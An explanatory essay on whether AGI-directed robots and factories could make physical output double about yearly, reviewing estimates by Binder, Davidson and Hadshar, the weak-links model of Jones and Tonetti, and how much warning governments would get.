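# Governing an AI-driven industrial explosion in robotics and manufacturing

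## What an industrial explosion is

An industrial explosion is a possible period of very fast growth in which automated factories and robots produce more automated factories and robots. An economy's physical output would double in about a year or less, compared with decades today. No country has come near this rate of growth, and it would require AI that can direct machines well enough to do nearly all manual work, which does not exist yet. The idea has roots in the 1930s, but most attempts to quantify it date from 2025 and 2026 and come from a small group of researchers.

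An economy's capital stock is all its factories, machines, power plants, buildings and other durable equipment. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. It is roughly 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate, which gives about 23 years at 3 percent a year and one year at 69 percent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Here it means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost, as defined in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that such an AI could do physical work too, because anything able to do every remote job can control things in real time and predict how objects move. People have also done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, so robots mostly lack a competent controller.

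An industrial explosion is distinctive because the economy can produce workers as well as machines. Today a company that opens a second factory has to find a second workforce, which no factory can make. According to Binder, extra factories would stand idle without more workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots and chips can do the jobs, the economy produces its own labour force. Machines and workers then increase together, and each round of building starts with more of both.

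*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an industrial explosion as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion", meaning growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure rather than in gross domestic product (GDP). GDP can fail to track physical output. When farming became vastly more productive, food got cheap and farming shrank to less than 1 percent of American GDP, even though harvests grew. If machines made everything, including more machines, prices could fall so far that GDP would be a poor measure of how much an economy can build. Neither MacAskill nor Binder sets a threshold, and the doubling time of about a year is a convention. An economy that doubled every twenty months by the same mechanism would raise nearly all the same questions.

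### Neighbouring ideas

The most closely related concept is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast growth in AI capability in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops with different delays. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the time it takes to train a new frontier model, about three months. It can design better chips, which then take many months to come into use in large numbers. And AI-directed robots can build more chip factories, each of which takes years. This third loop overlaps with an industrial explosion, because robots that mine, haul and build for the chip industry are doing industrial work. Otherwise, each explosion could happen without the other. Better software needs no new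 factories, and Binder arrives at very fast physical growth while assuming no self-improving AI.

Ordinary automation has replaced workers for two centuries without causing an industrial explosion. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most past productivity growth in key American sectors to better machines. They see automation's main benefit as moving tasks from slow-improving people to fast-improving machines. But people kept the remaining tasks, which limited how much the machines could produce. The obvious objection to an industrial explosion is that a few jobs machines cannot do might likewise hold back everything else. Binder replies that if humans must still handle one task in 20, the workers who leave the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This calculation treats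 workers as interchangeable, but a former cashier can learn to carry bricks sooner than to align the optics in a chip factory. The 20-fold figure is therefore best read as a ceiling that holds when the leftover tasks are easy to learn.

An industrial explosion also differs from an investment boom, such as today's data-centre building, in which companies spend heavily and quickly on one kind of equipment. Electricians and crane operators still do the building, and a finished data centre does not by itself supply more of them, so the boom slows when workers or money run out. An industrial explosion would add to its own supply of labour. The two would look alike at first. Binder expects that if AGI arrived tomorrow, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.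 A better sign of an industrial explosion would be a steady fall in the human labour needed for each new factory, including labour throughout its supply chain.

### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar label a rough research note, describes how an industrial explosion might unfold. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could first direct human labour, before robots are good enough to be useful. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would coach them in real time, redesign the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar calculate the combined effect by multiplying three gains.

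| Source of the gain | Rough factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | An assumption: office workers move to physical jobs |
| Together | about 10 | The product is 12, which they round down |

The factors probably overlap, since well-run firms also tend to hire better workers and own better machines. Carl Shulman, a researcher who made much the same argument in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated a five- to tenfold gain from raising workers everywhere to rich-country productivity. He called that view naive because it ignores the delay in building new tools for them. The gain comes only once, because people can work only so efficiently and coaching them does not increase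 their number.

Self-reinforcing growth begins with fully autonomous robot factories. Forethought expects people to hand over work gradually, keeping the tasks where they have the strongest advantage until robots outperform the best manual workers at all of them. Many of the early robots might do little except make more robots, because no other use would pay as well. The group tentatively guesses that the first doublings would each take on the order of a year.

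Davidson and Hadshar's last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build because they have more surface area for their volume, so they can take in material faster. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves faster than animals do. Fruit flies, which have brains and can manipulate objects, double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and Forethought takes days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could ever double. This stage is the most speculative, but the policy problems arise even without it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman noted that non-biological nanotechnology is controversial and preferred not to rely on it.

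Forethought expects an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion because cognitive work, and AI research in particular, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves written records from which AI systems can learn, and avoids the friction of the real world. It also expects industrial growth to be slower at first, for two reasons. The first is that robot technology may improve more slowly. It doubles perhaps every one to four years, while AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Because those ranges overlap, the second reason, construction time, is stronger. A developer who trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company that designs the perfect humanoid robot needs years to make millions. One discussant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t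 Need Humans?* allows even longer, with 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

### What it is that copies itself

A whole set of factories could copy itself. Some machines would make parts for other machines, which would make parts for still others, until the set had produced a copy of everything in it. Forethought thinks individual robots probably will not copy themselves.

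The engineer Eric Drexler goes further and doubts that humanoid robots belong in such factories at all. His *Toward deep automation* gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each performing one motion, does the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line yields 1,000 times the output for the same money. General-purpose robots would mostly help to set up the lines. The prices and speeds are illustrative, but the example shows why counting humanoid robots would be a poor way to measure automated industry.

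*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the findings of a 1980 NASA summer study on a self-copying factory for the Moon. The study team used the term "closure" for the problem of whether a set of machines can supply all the materials, energy and instructions needed to build the same set again. One way to test for closure is to list the parts of a factory, then the parts of the machines that make those parts, and so on. The list stays finite, which makes copying possible, only if each part adds fewer than one new part on average. The world economy, including its people, already has closure, since it produces the machines that make all other machines. An industrial explosion would therefore only require removing people from this closed loop, not inventing a new kind of self-copying device. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines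 could be.

### Two borderline cases

A plant where robots build robots might still buy chips and gearboxes from human-staffed suppliers. Engineers who studied manufacturing in space called such purchases "vitamin parts", meaning light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics and ball bearings. Freitas and Gilbreath report that some early studies put them at only 4 to 10 percent of what a space factory would need. Even if the robot plant bought that small a share of its inputs, its suppliers could soon limit its growth. Suppose it starts by using 1 percent of the world's precision gearboxes and doubles in size every year, while gearbox production stays constant. During the seventh year it would need every gearbox in the world, and after that it could grow no faster than its suppliers.

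So the plant is a fast-growing business inside an ordinary economy, though it might still be the start of something larger. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models an autonomous sector that first takes goods from the outside economy, reinvests everything it makes, and eventually dominates. Outside money makes the sector dominate sooner but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. The model assumes the sector can make all its own inputs, which the robot plant cannot do until machines also run the chip and gearbox factories.

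Suppose a country automates completely but consumes everything it makes. It has what might be called automated productive capacity, meaning capital stock that can produce goods, including more capital, without human workers, but it has no industrial explosion. Let *a* be yearly output per unit of capital, *s* the share of output the country reinvests, and *d* the share of its capital that wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at the rate *sa* − *d*. With invented round numbers, *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the capital stock doubles in about nine months if the country reinvests all its output and in about 21 months if it reinvests half. If it reinvests one-tenth, the capital stock stays constant, and if it reinvests nothing, the stock shrinks as the machines wear out. Its citizens might live very well for a while. But the country could start growing at any time if its owners or government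 decided to reinvest more, and an observer who watched only its growth rate would miss how much had changed.

A reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) questioned whether anyone would want that much output, asking who would be buying a car every other day. Demand for higher living standards could absorb the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Past that point, growth at full speed would need another motive, most likely competition between companies and rivalry between states.

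### Where the idea comes from

Two of the ideas behind an industrial explosion come from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, a paper of the late 1930s, he described an economy whose goods are made mainly from one another, and asked which production processes it would use and how fast it could grow. To keep the problem manageable, he assumed that labour could grow without limit. This was false of every real economy, but AGI and robots would make it roughly true. He later worked on machines that reproduce. One of them would float in a "sea" of spare parts, pick out the ones listed on its instruction tape, assemble a duplicate and copy the tape into it. He didn't explain how the parts would be made, a gap that the NASA team's work on closure tried to fill.

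The NASA team imagined a 100-ton "seed" factory that would spend a year setting itself up on the Moon and then produce its own weight in machinery every working year. In Freitas and Gilbreath's table, simple doubling gives 512 factories after ten working years, with an output of 51,200 tons a year. If the factories help build one another instead of each copying itself alone, the output passes 1.2 million tons.

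In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Total labour was the sum of human and machine labour, and investors could add machine workers whenever the return justified the price. With parameters Hanson considered conservative, world economic growth rose from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, and the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 18 months. Reserving a small set of jobs for humans lengthened the doubling time to 27 months. Growth was this fast partly because the model assumed that computer prices halve every two years. It also assumed that new capital appears instantly, so it cannot be used to estimate how quickly factories could build more factories.

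On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set like it. Based on the weight of what the car industry produces, he estimated that it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He identified capital costs as the main difficulty. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, but an industrial system that doubles in one year has to recover most of that cost in the first, which raises capital costs about tenfold. He thought savings elsewhere would offset this and guessed that the system could double in less than a year. Instead of rough figures, Binder's *Part 1* used official statistics on what each American industry buys from the others, and estimated a doubling time of about a year.

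### Why speed matters for policy

Suppose a country has 100 fully automated factories and the number doubles every year. It will have 3,200 after five years and 102,400 after ten, so nearly all the growth comes in the second half of the decade. If a law takes two years to pass, there will be four times as many factories when it passes as when drafting began. Nobody knows whether growth could continue at that pace for ten years, but even three or four doublings would strain the way governments work.

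If industry doubled every year and owners reinvested, a government that took five years to settle on taxes or public shares would be bargaining with people who controlled 32 times as much machinery as when it started. A two-year permit review means giving up little growth at 3 percent a year, but it would mean giving up two doublings at this pace, so officials would face heavy pressure to waive it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country that waived such reviews and grew as fast as possible would soon hold most of the world's industry. Environmental damage that looks minor one year could be eight times as large three years later, before anyone has finished measuring it.

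Rapid growth also makes the security concerns more serious. Civilian factories could switch to making weapons, and the faster a country adds factories, the less time its rivals have to notice and respond. A lead that would hardly matter in an ordinary economy becomes large. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production. The institutions that would have to respond keep to fixed timetables even in emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

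## How fast factories could copy themselves

The estimate that an automated economy could double about every year rests on four premises: that AGI can run nearly all machines, that its labour is cheap, that factories and machines can then reproduce as fast as their supply chains allow, and that their owners reinvest most of what they make. Each premise has drawn objections, some from economists who expect AI to keep improving quickly.

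Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought gives a rough estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of factories, machines and other capital. They used it to produce about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases. If all of that value took the form of new capital, manufacturers would produce as much capital as they already own in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). The note mistakenly prints both dollar figures in billions and inverts the formula. Dividing yearly value by capital gives 0.48, which is a growth rate, not a length of time.

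The 2.1 years is a simple payback time, and capital doubles sooner because new machines start producing before then. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year and doubles in about 17 months. If 8 percent of the capital also wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.40 and doubling takes about 21 months.

Davidson and Hadshar leave out both compounding and wear, but adjust their two-year estimate of the doubling time for other factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen it. The estimate also treats wages, very roughly half the cost of making capital, as money owners could reinvest, which makes it too short. But robots would cost less than workers and could run the factories day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate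 is roughly a year or less, mostly because of the management gain.

A larger problem with this calculation is that it counts only the capital that manufacturers own. Factories also need electricity, ore, freight and construction, and the industries that supply these have their own power plants, mines and trucks. Manufacturing cannot keep doubling unless those industries double too, so a better estimate has to include capital across the whole supply chain.

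### Whether AI could run the machines

Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But Binder notes that they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. AI is starting to change this. Language models operate robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of people controlling them remotely can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder also thinks crude hands would often be good enough. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Many of them presumably also had one good hand, though.

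Robots still have to learn, and Forethought points out that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests, based on a model, that this problem could shrink as automation spreads. In the model, accumulating only data or only capital gives finite growth, but accumulating both lets output grow without limit because each reinforces the other. Progress would be hardest at the beginning, when few robots are at work and there is little data to learn from.

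The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he expects firms to profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. He also says that huge productivity gains would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His numbers therefore reflect a forecast of AI progress and do not contradict Binder, who asks what would happen if AGI arrived. Binder objects that this kind of forecast essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

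Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, because AI will affect GDP only after long delays. Part of their disagreement with Binder is that they forecast GDP over a fixed period, while he calculates physical growth after full automation. Both could be right for quite a while. For example, if an automated sector starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows at 2 percent, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth in its fifth year and about 10 in its eighth.

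The sceptics have some historical support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, Matt Clancy points out that several transformative technologies have arrived since the first Industrial Revolution without causing such growth. He grants that growth has accelerated before, sometimes reaching double digits, so he thinks there is some chance it will do so again. Binder's answer is that no earlier technology let an economy manufacture its own workers. That is a good reason to expect a different outcome, but it also means that no past case can confirm his estimate.

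### Jobs that only people can do

What if AI can run most machines but not all of them? Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of essential tasks, or "weak links", where plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. How far one task can replace another depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set at 0.3. A value of zero would mean no substitution at all. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

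(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The estimated gains in output are surprisingly small. Making software, which is 2 percent of GDP, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Making half of all paid labour, about a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise it by less than a fifth. If machines did 95 percent of tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

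Binder's reply allows a 20-fold gain in the same case, which is more than four doublings, while a 3.6-fold gain is less than two. Most of the gap arises because the 3.6-fold figure assumes that nothing else changes, so every worker stays in the same job. In a simplified version of their model, Jones and Tonetti let workers move into the tasks that machines cannot do. If people who were spread evenly over all tasks move into one-twentieth of them, each of those tasks gets 20 times the labour. Multiplying this by the 3.6-fold gain gives a total gain of about 72-fold. The weak-links model therefore supports Binder's reply if workers can move freely.

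However, Jones and Tonetti count tasks that machines took over long ago, and they estimate that machines already did 81 percent of all tasks in 2023. By that count, the last 5 percent of tasks is about a quarter of what people still do, so moving everyone into it would raise the labour there less than fourfold. Binder's 20-fold figure requires the stronger assumption that AI takes over 19 of every 20 jobs people do today.

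The speed of copying also depends on which tasks still need people. Binder argues that an automated economy can copy itself whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, since none of them is needed to build a factory. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep for decades. Two of their examples, comforting a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten, fit Binder's argument, but another is rewiring a renovated building. If robots could not do that kind of work, factory construction would slow down.

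In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The disagreement is largely about when this will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

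Another criticism is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same general way. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks are holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment, because the slow growth of human labour is the main thing slowing growth in the model. Binder's calculation is an extreme version of this idea. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, review a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo that also explores it, in which AGI makes growth depend on computing power instead of human labour. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

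### What machine labour would cost

Forethought imagines robots that can do any manual job and have an unlimited supply of AI systems to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, directed as well as the best workers, do twice as much in each hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. (The formula in Davidson and Hadshar's summary is upside down here too, since payback is cost divided by yearly earnings.)

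Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a robot could earn back its price in six weeks. It values the robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000. The two estimates assume nearly the same earnings but different prices, and Binder's is $30,000. He says humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make few of them and custom-engineer many of the parts. A humanoid needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. The robot maker Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized model.

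Neither payback time is a doubling time, because a robot that has earned back its price has not yet built another robot, and someone also has to build the factory. Like Shulman, Forethought corrects for having to recover the factory's cost sooner. With a two-year doubling time, the factory's share of a robot's price rises fivefold instead of tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar think robots' earnings could cover this increase because robots would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. They would actually earn 4.8 times as much, so the margin is thinner than Davidson and Hadshar suggest, although factory costs are only part of a robot's price. Building faster would also raise costs, since doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks.

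These corrections raise Forethought's estimate to between one and two years. Using AI to replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost would lower it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the one based on factory accounts. Both payback calculations also value a robot's work at human wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself, so the six-week estimate fits the first robots better than later ones.

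Robots would also need computing power. Binder starts from a rough estimate that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion operations a second, so one server, costing $425,000 with its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. He says it would pay for itself in about a week, but by his own figures, 130 workers at $70,000 each earn $9.1 million a year, so it would take nearly two and a half weeks. The brain estimate matters far more, because its plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the same server would replace one or two people and take almost five years to pay for itself. Binder expects any such expense to be short-lived, because the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. If the first AGI cost as much as a human worker, he argues, it would cost a fraction as much within a year.

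### The self-reproduction rate

Input-output tables help to estimate how quickly capital could make more capital if machine labour is cheap. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the tables take years to compile. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

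A simple model economy has only machine shops and steel mills, and nothing wears out. Each year, a machine in a shop can turn one ton of steel into a new machine, and a machine in a mill can make one ton of steel. Every machine in a shop therefore needs another in a mill to supply it. If the economy has 100 machines, it should put 50 in each place. It then makes new machines at a rate of 50 a year, which is a continuous growth rate of 50% a year, and doubles in about 17 months. An estimate that ignored the mills would put the doubling time at about eight months, because each machine in a shop makes another in a year.

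Suppose each machine needs a robot to run it. If a robot costs a tenth as much as a machine, each new machine requires 10 percent more production, so the economy's growth rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. If robots cost as much as machines, the rate halves to 0.25.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces in a year. *A* gives the goods an industry uses up for each dollar of output, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *K* the stock of capital it needs. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

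*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Only one value of *g* allows every industry to produce a positive amount. This is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Binder calls it the von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to grow at this rate. Machinery would make up about 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, and construction nearly 20 percent instead of 5. Changing the mix would take several years, so the self-reproduction rate describes growth after this transition.

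The result depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. *Part 1* gives these rates, with the costs of robots and computing included:

| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate with tenfold robot and computing costs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in today's shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
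| Nearly round the clock | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 | 1.0 year |

"Nearly round the clock" means wartime-style shifts with realistic pauses for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between this case and the theoretical maximum, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews. Costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays would together reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, at which the economy would double in 1.2 years.

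Binder's table shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would cut the growth rate by about two-fifths, although he writes in his article for a general audience that the effect would not be significant. An economy that doubles every 18 months would still be extraordinary, but the cost of machine labour clearly matters. The test also covers only a tenfold increase, while the brain estimate allows for a hundredfold increase in computing needs.

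More data could partly fix the calculation's weaknesses. The tables are in dollars and average together factories that may work very differently. Capital figures exist for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assumes that each detailed industry needs as much capital per dollar of output as its broad group. He finds comparable rates for other rich countries. When he repeats the American calculation with the coarser international data, assuming free labour, he gets 0.54 instead of 0.61. This check supports the arithmetic, but it can't reveal a shortage of a special part that no table lists separately.

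Semiconductors are the most obvious candidate for such a shortage. One reader of *Part 1* argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, perhaps after the first few doublings, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic costs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry more. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry. Chips could still hold back growth despite their small share of capital, because robots can't work without them. That depends on whether extra spending can speed up chip production, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on that.

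### Production methods for cheap labour

Today's factories use a lot of machinery to save on expensive workers. If labour were nearly free, owners would use more of it and less machinery. Binder's later work estimates how much faster factories could then copy themselves, using only production methods that exist or have existed. His central range for the self-reproduction rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means a doubling every four to eight months.

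The most certain gain comes from removing what factories need only because people work there, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. That alone gives a rate of 0.88, even with construction delays. Owners could also run average plants more like the best ones, use more labour with less machinery, and buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so paying extra for durability would make little sense. With all of these changes, the rate reaches about 1.3.

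Binder also calculated the self-reproduction rate from older American input-output tables, which go back to 1947. The rate has more than halved since then because companies kept adding machinery to replace workers. A steel mill with many workers and little equipment became too expensive to run as wages rose, but it could be worth running again if robots supplied the labour. Binder identified 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades and used a program to pick the cheapest method for each from five different years. The resulting rate is 1.12 with only the most reliable comparisons and without the costs of human workplaces, and 1.7 to 1.8 with all 97 products and the other improvements.

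These figures are less certain than those in *Part 1*. Economists have measured how companies swap labour for machines when wages change a little, and Binder extrapolates their results to labour that costs 8 percent of today's wage. He also has not recalculated how much faster the new methods would use up raw materials. On the other hand, he assumes no new inventions, which seems unlikely in an economy full of AI researchers.

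### Whether owners would reinvest

All of the rates so far assume that nobody consumes anything. To allow for consumption, *Part 1* uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for how fast a planner would choose to let an economy grow:

*g* = (*r* − ρ) / η.

Here *r* is the self-reproduction rate, and ρ is impatience, which includes the fear that a disaster will destroy what people save. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results correspond to ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, which reduce a rate of 0.59 to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years. The doubling time would be 17 months with η = 1, the most common answer in a survey of more than 200 economists, and nearly three years with η = 2.

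Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume much less saving. They fix investment at 20 percent of GDP, start with $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and assume 5 percent of capital wears out each year. At those rates, an economy that automated every job but never improved its machines would grow by only 3 percent a year. If it reinvested all its output, it would grow by 35 percent. Explosive growth in their model therefore has to come from better machines, while in Binder's it comes from saving. This difference may matter as much as weak links, though it gets less attention.

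Binder thinks competition would keep investment high. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. Companies competing for market share would face similar pressure. The argument is plausible when rivals are closely matched, but a company or country with a safe lead could consume more and still stay ahead.

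The argument about who would buy all the output is about the same premise. Some readers responded to the question about buying a car every other day that factories can use other factories' output, so growth does not depend on consumers. One compared this to a video game in which the player covers an alien planet with ever larger factories. Others suggested arms races or vast ideological projects as sources of demand. The reader who had asked the question replied that these were special scenarios and not the normal course of an economy, which seems fair.

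Full automation also faces a financing problem. Workers' savings help fund investment today, including in machines that replace workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation can pay for itself without those savings, a point it calls "breakaway". An economy with all the necessary technology could still fail to reach breakaway if workers' savings fell before owners were saving enough to make up the difference. Very short payback times would make breakaway easier to reach, since owners would soon have large profits to reinvest, but the savings gap could be a serious obstacle if robots took years to pay for themselves.

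### Possibility and likelihood

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". This is true of the calculations, which don't include the probability that AGI will arrive, that governments will allow the factories or that owners will keep investing. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

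His case that an industrial explosion is likely rests on incentives instead. He argues that slow adoption would delay one by a few years at most, and that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighboring state. Stopping them everywhere would require every country to resist enormous profits indefinitely. These arguments are reasonable, but the input-output tables do not test them, so a reader could accept every growth rate in *Part 1* and still reject them.

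The estimates also support one another less than they seem to. Binder cites Davidson and Hadshar's result as consistent with his own, but they thank him and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the method based on factory accounts, and Arnscheidt did substantial early work on the project that became Binder's series. Binder also thanks Davidson for comments, and Moorhouse, who interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast, gave feedback on Davidson and Hadshar's note. Researchers in a small field often read each other's drafts, and this doesn't make the numbers wrong, but their agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than the same answer from people working independently. Hanson's older estimate comes from outside this group, but it relies on falling computer prices and so cannot confirm theirs.

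## How much warning governments would get

Yearly doublings could begin only after the economy had changed its mix of industries. Binder estimates that American energy output would take about four to five years to double once robots and AI could do all the work, and about half as long to double again. Governments would therefore have a few years in which industry was visibly changing but had not yet outgrown the rest of the economy. They might have longer if automation arrived gradually.

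### Why the first doubling is slow

Binder's model of an automated sector that starts inside an ordinary economy gives a first estimate of the delay. Let *g* be the self-reproduction rate and *i* the share of the outside economy's GDP that investors put into the sector each year. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, the sector matches the outside economy after

*t* = ln(1 + *gk* / *i*) / *g* years.

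The time it takes total output to double depends logarithmically on outside investment, so even large differences in investment change it relatively little. If investors put in 13 percent of GDP, about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve.

The sector would also be easy to miss while it was small. A sector that doubles every year takes 6.6 years to grow from 1 percent of the economy's size to 100 percent, but only 3.3 years from 10 percent. Governments would therefore get twice as much warning if their statistics could detect the sector at 1 percent rather than 10 percent.

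Binder's more detailed model covers 71 American industries. Each can produce only as much as its equipment allows, and each needs supplies from the others. Binder holds consumption at today's level and has a computer find the investment plan that makes the fastest-growing mix of industries as large as possible by the end. The exact goal hardly matters over a long enough period, because the best way to get more of anything, even shoes, is to build up machinery first and switch to making shoes at the end.

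In this model, machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so fewer spare resources can be redirected to it, and power plants require a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years utilities output takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

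| Conditions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Estimated robot and computing costs, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, equipment running round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that a new plant starts working the moment someone pays for it. In reality, plants take time to build, and they use up steel and labour before they produce anything. Binder considers a lag of half a year plausible for buildings and a tenth of a year for equipment, an average of 0.3 to 0.5 years. That would delay the first doubling in the round-the-clock case from 2.4 years to about four.

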